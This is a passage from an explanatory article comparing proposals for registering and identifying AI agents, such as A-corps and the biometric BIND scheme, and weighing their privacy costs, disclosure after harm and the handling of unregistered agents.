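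Agents can also reveal more about their users than browsers do. A visit to an airline's website shows an interest in flying, whereas a traveller might tell an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and arrives in time for a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

Chan and colleagues raised similar concerns in 2024, comparing IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. They also warned that companies could use information in IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

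This is a strong objection to putting a permanent personal identifier on every request. It matters less for ordering the coffee filter, because the shop needs a delivery address anyway. People would lose the most in searching, reading and other activities they can now do without giving a name.

Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. All the proposals keep that person's name out of ordinary transactions to some extent, but somebody can usually still find it.

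| Proposal | What the shop sees | Who could name the person |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | An instance and a description of the system | The operator, if it checked its customers |
| A-corps | The A-corp's registered identity | The registry |
| Binding Agent ID | A registered agent and a user identifier | Presumably the institution that checked her identity |
| BIND | An agent with approved access | Two services that combine their records |

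### Disclosing names only after harm

Arbel and colleagues compare their system to a payment card. A shop sees that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal process requires disclosure. But they also want transparent ownership, with public records of any change of owner. The comparison would hold only if the registry kept owners' names confidential, since a shop could otherwise look up who owns an A-corp.

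Disclosure after harm is a reasonable compromise, but the records have to exist before anything goes wrong, so hackers could steal them and a government could demand them to find a critic. Courts may also have to order disclosure based on an accusation, since the victim often can't prove a case without knowing whom to sue. Hardly anyone would go to court over a loss as small as a €30 filter.

Dividing the records between two services would reduce the risk. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes BIND, a system that combines a user's face data with an agent's ID and permissions in one token. An identity service checks the face data and records who approved the token. A separate service records the agent and what it may do. An investigator needs both sets of records to find out who authorised an action.

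The protection disappears if one company runs both services or a government orders both to cooperate. The identity service also holds a database of faces, which people can't change after a leak as they would a password. The basic design stores this database unprotected, although Benjamin and colleagues say other techniques could secure it.

BIND would also inconvenience users. On one set of test photographs, it rejected about one in 25 genuine matches at a setting that let no impostors through. If an agent brings in another agent partway through a task, the new one needs the user's approval. Benjamin and colleagues suggest limiting this to critical tasks.

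An agent could instead use a different identifier with each service. Services would then find it harder to compare their records, but they also couldn't recognise an owner that another service had banned.

Probably the best way to limit the loss of privacy is to require registration for fewer activities. Chan and colleagues suggested concentrating on large financial transactions and on agents that contact people. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their rule for areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Agents could then browse without identifying anyone. But a fraudster could stay below any threshold by stealing small amounts from thousands of people. The rule would therefore also have to consider an agent's total activity, which is hard to measure without some way to link its transactions.

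### Agents whose owners won't register

Some people run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest giving them a simple service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt can automate this because it checks only that the applicant controls a web address. But linking an agent to a legally answerable person requires checking that person's identity, which costs more and is the part many people object to.

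Fraudsters could avoid registration by having an open model pose as a human customer, since the A-corp proposal wouldn't require new credentials from people shopping for themselves. Chan and colleagues suggested, as a temporary measure, tests that distinguish humans from software, but they expected AI to get better at passing them.

Arbel and colleagues also expect some businesses to cooperate with unregistered agents. A money launderer may prefer an anonymous counterparty, and an ordinary shop may not want to lose sales by asking whether an agent is registered. Making businesses share liability would give the shop a reason to check, but it would do little to deter the money launderer, who is already breaking the law.

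Companies that process payments or rent out computing power could refuse unregistered agents too. That would hinder large operations more than a single agent on a laptop. An unregistered agent could also get a registered one to buy things for it, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

Strict rules could exclude activists and hobbyists without stopping determined criminals. Google's Android rule leaves a slower route for unregistered apps, and online services could do something similar for agents. A shop could refuse credit to an unregistered agent but let it browse and place small prepaid orders, since the shop has little need to know who sent the agent once the payment has cleared.
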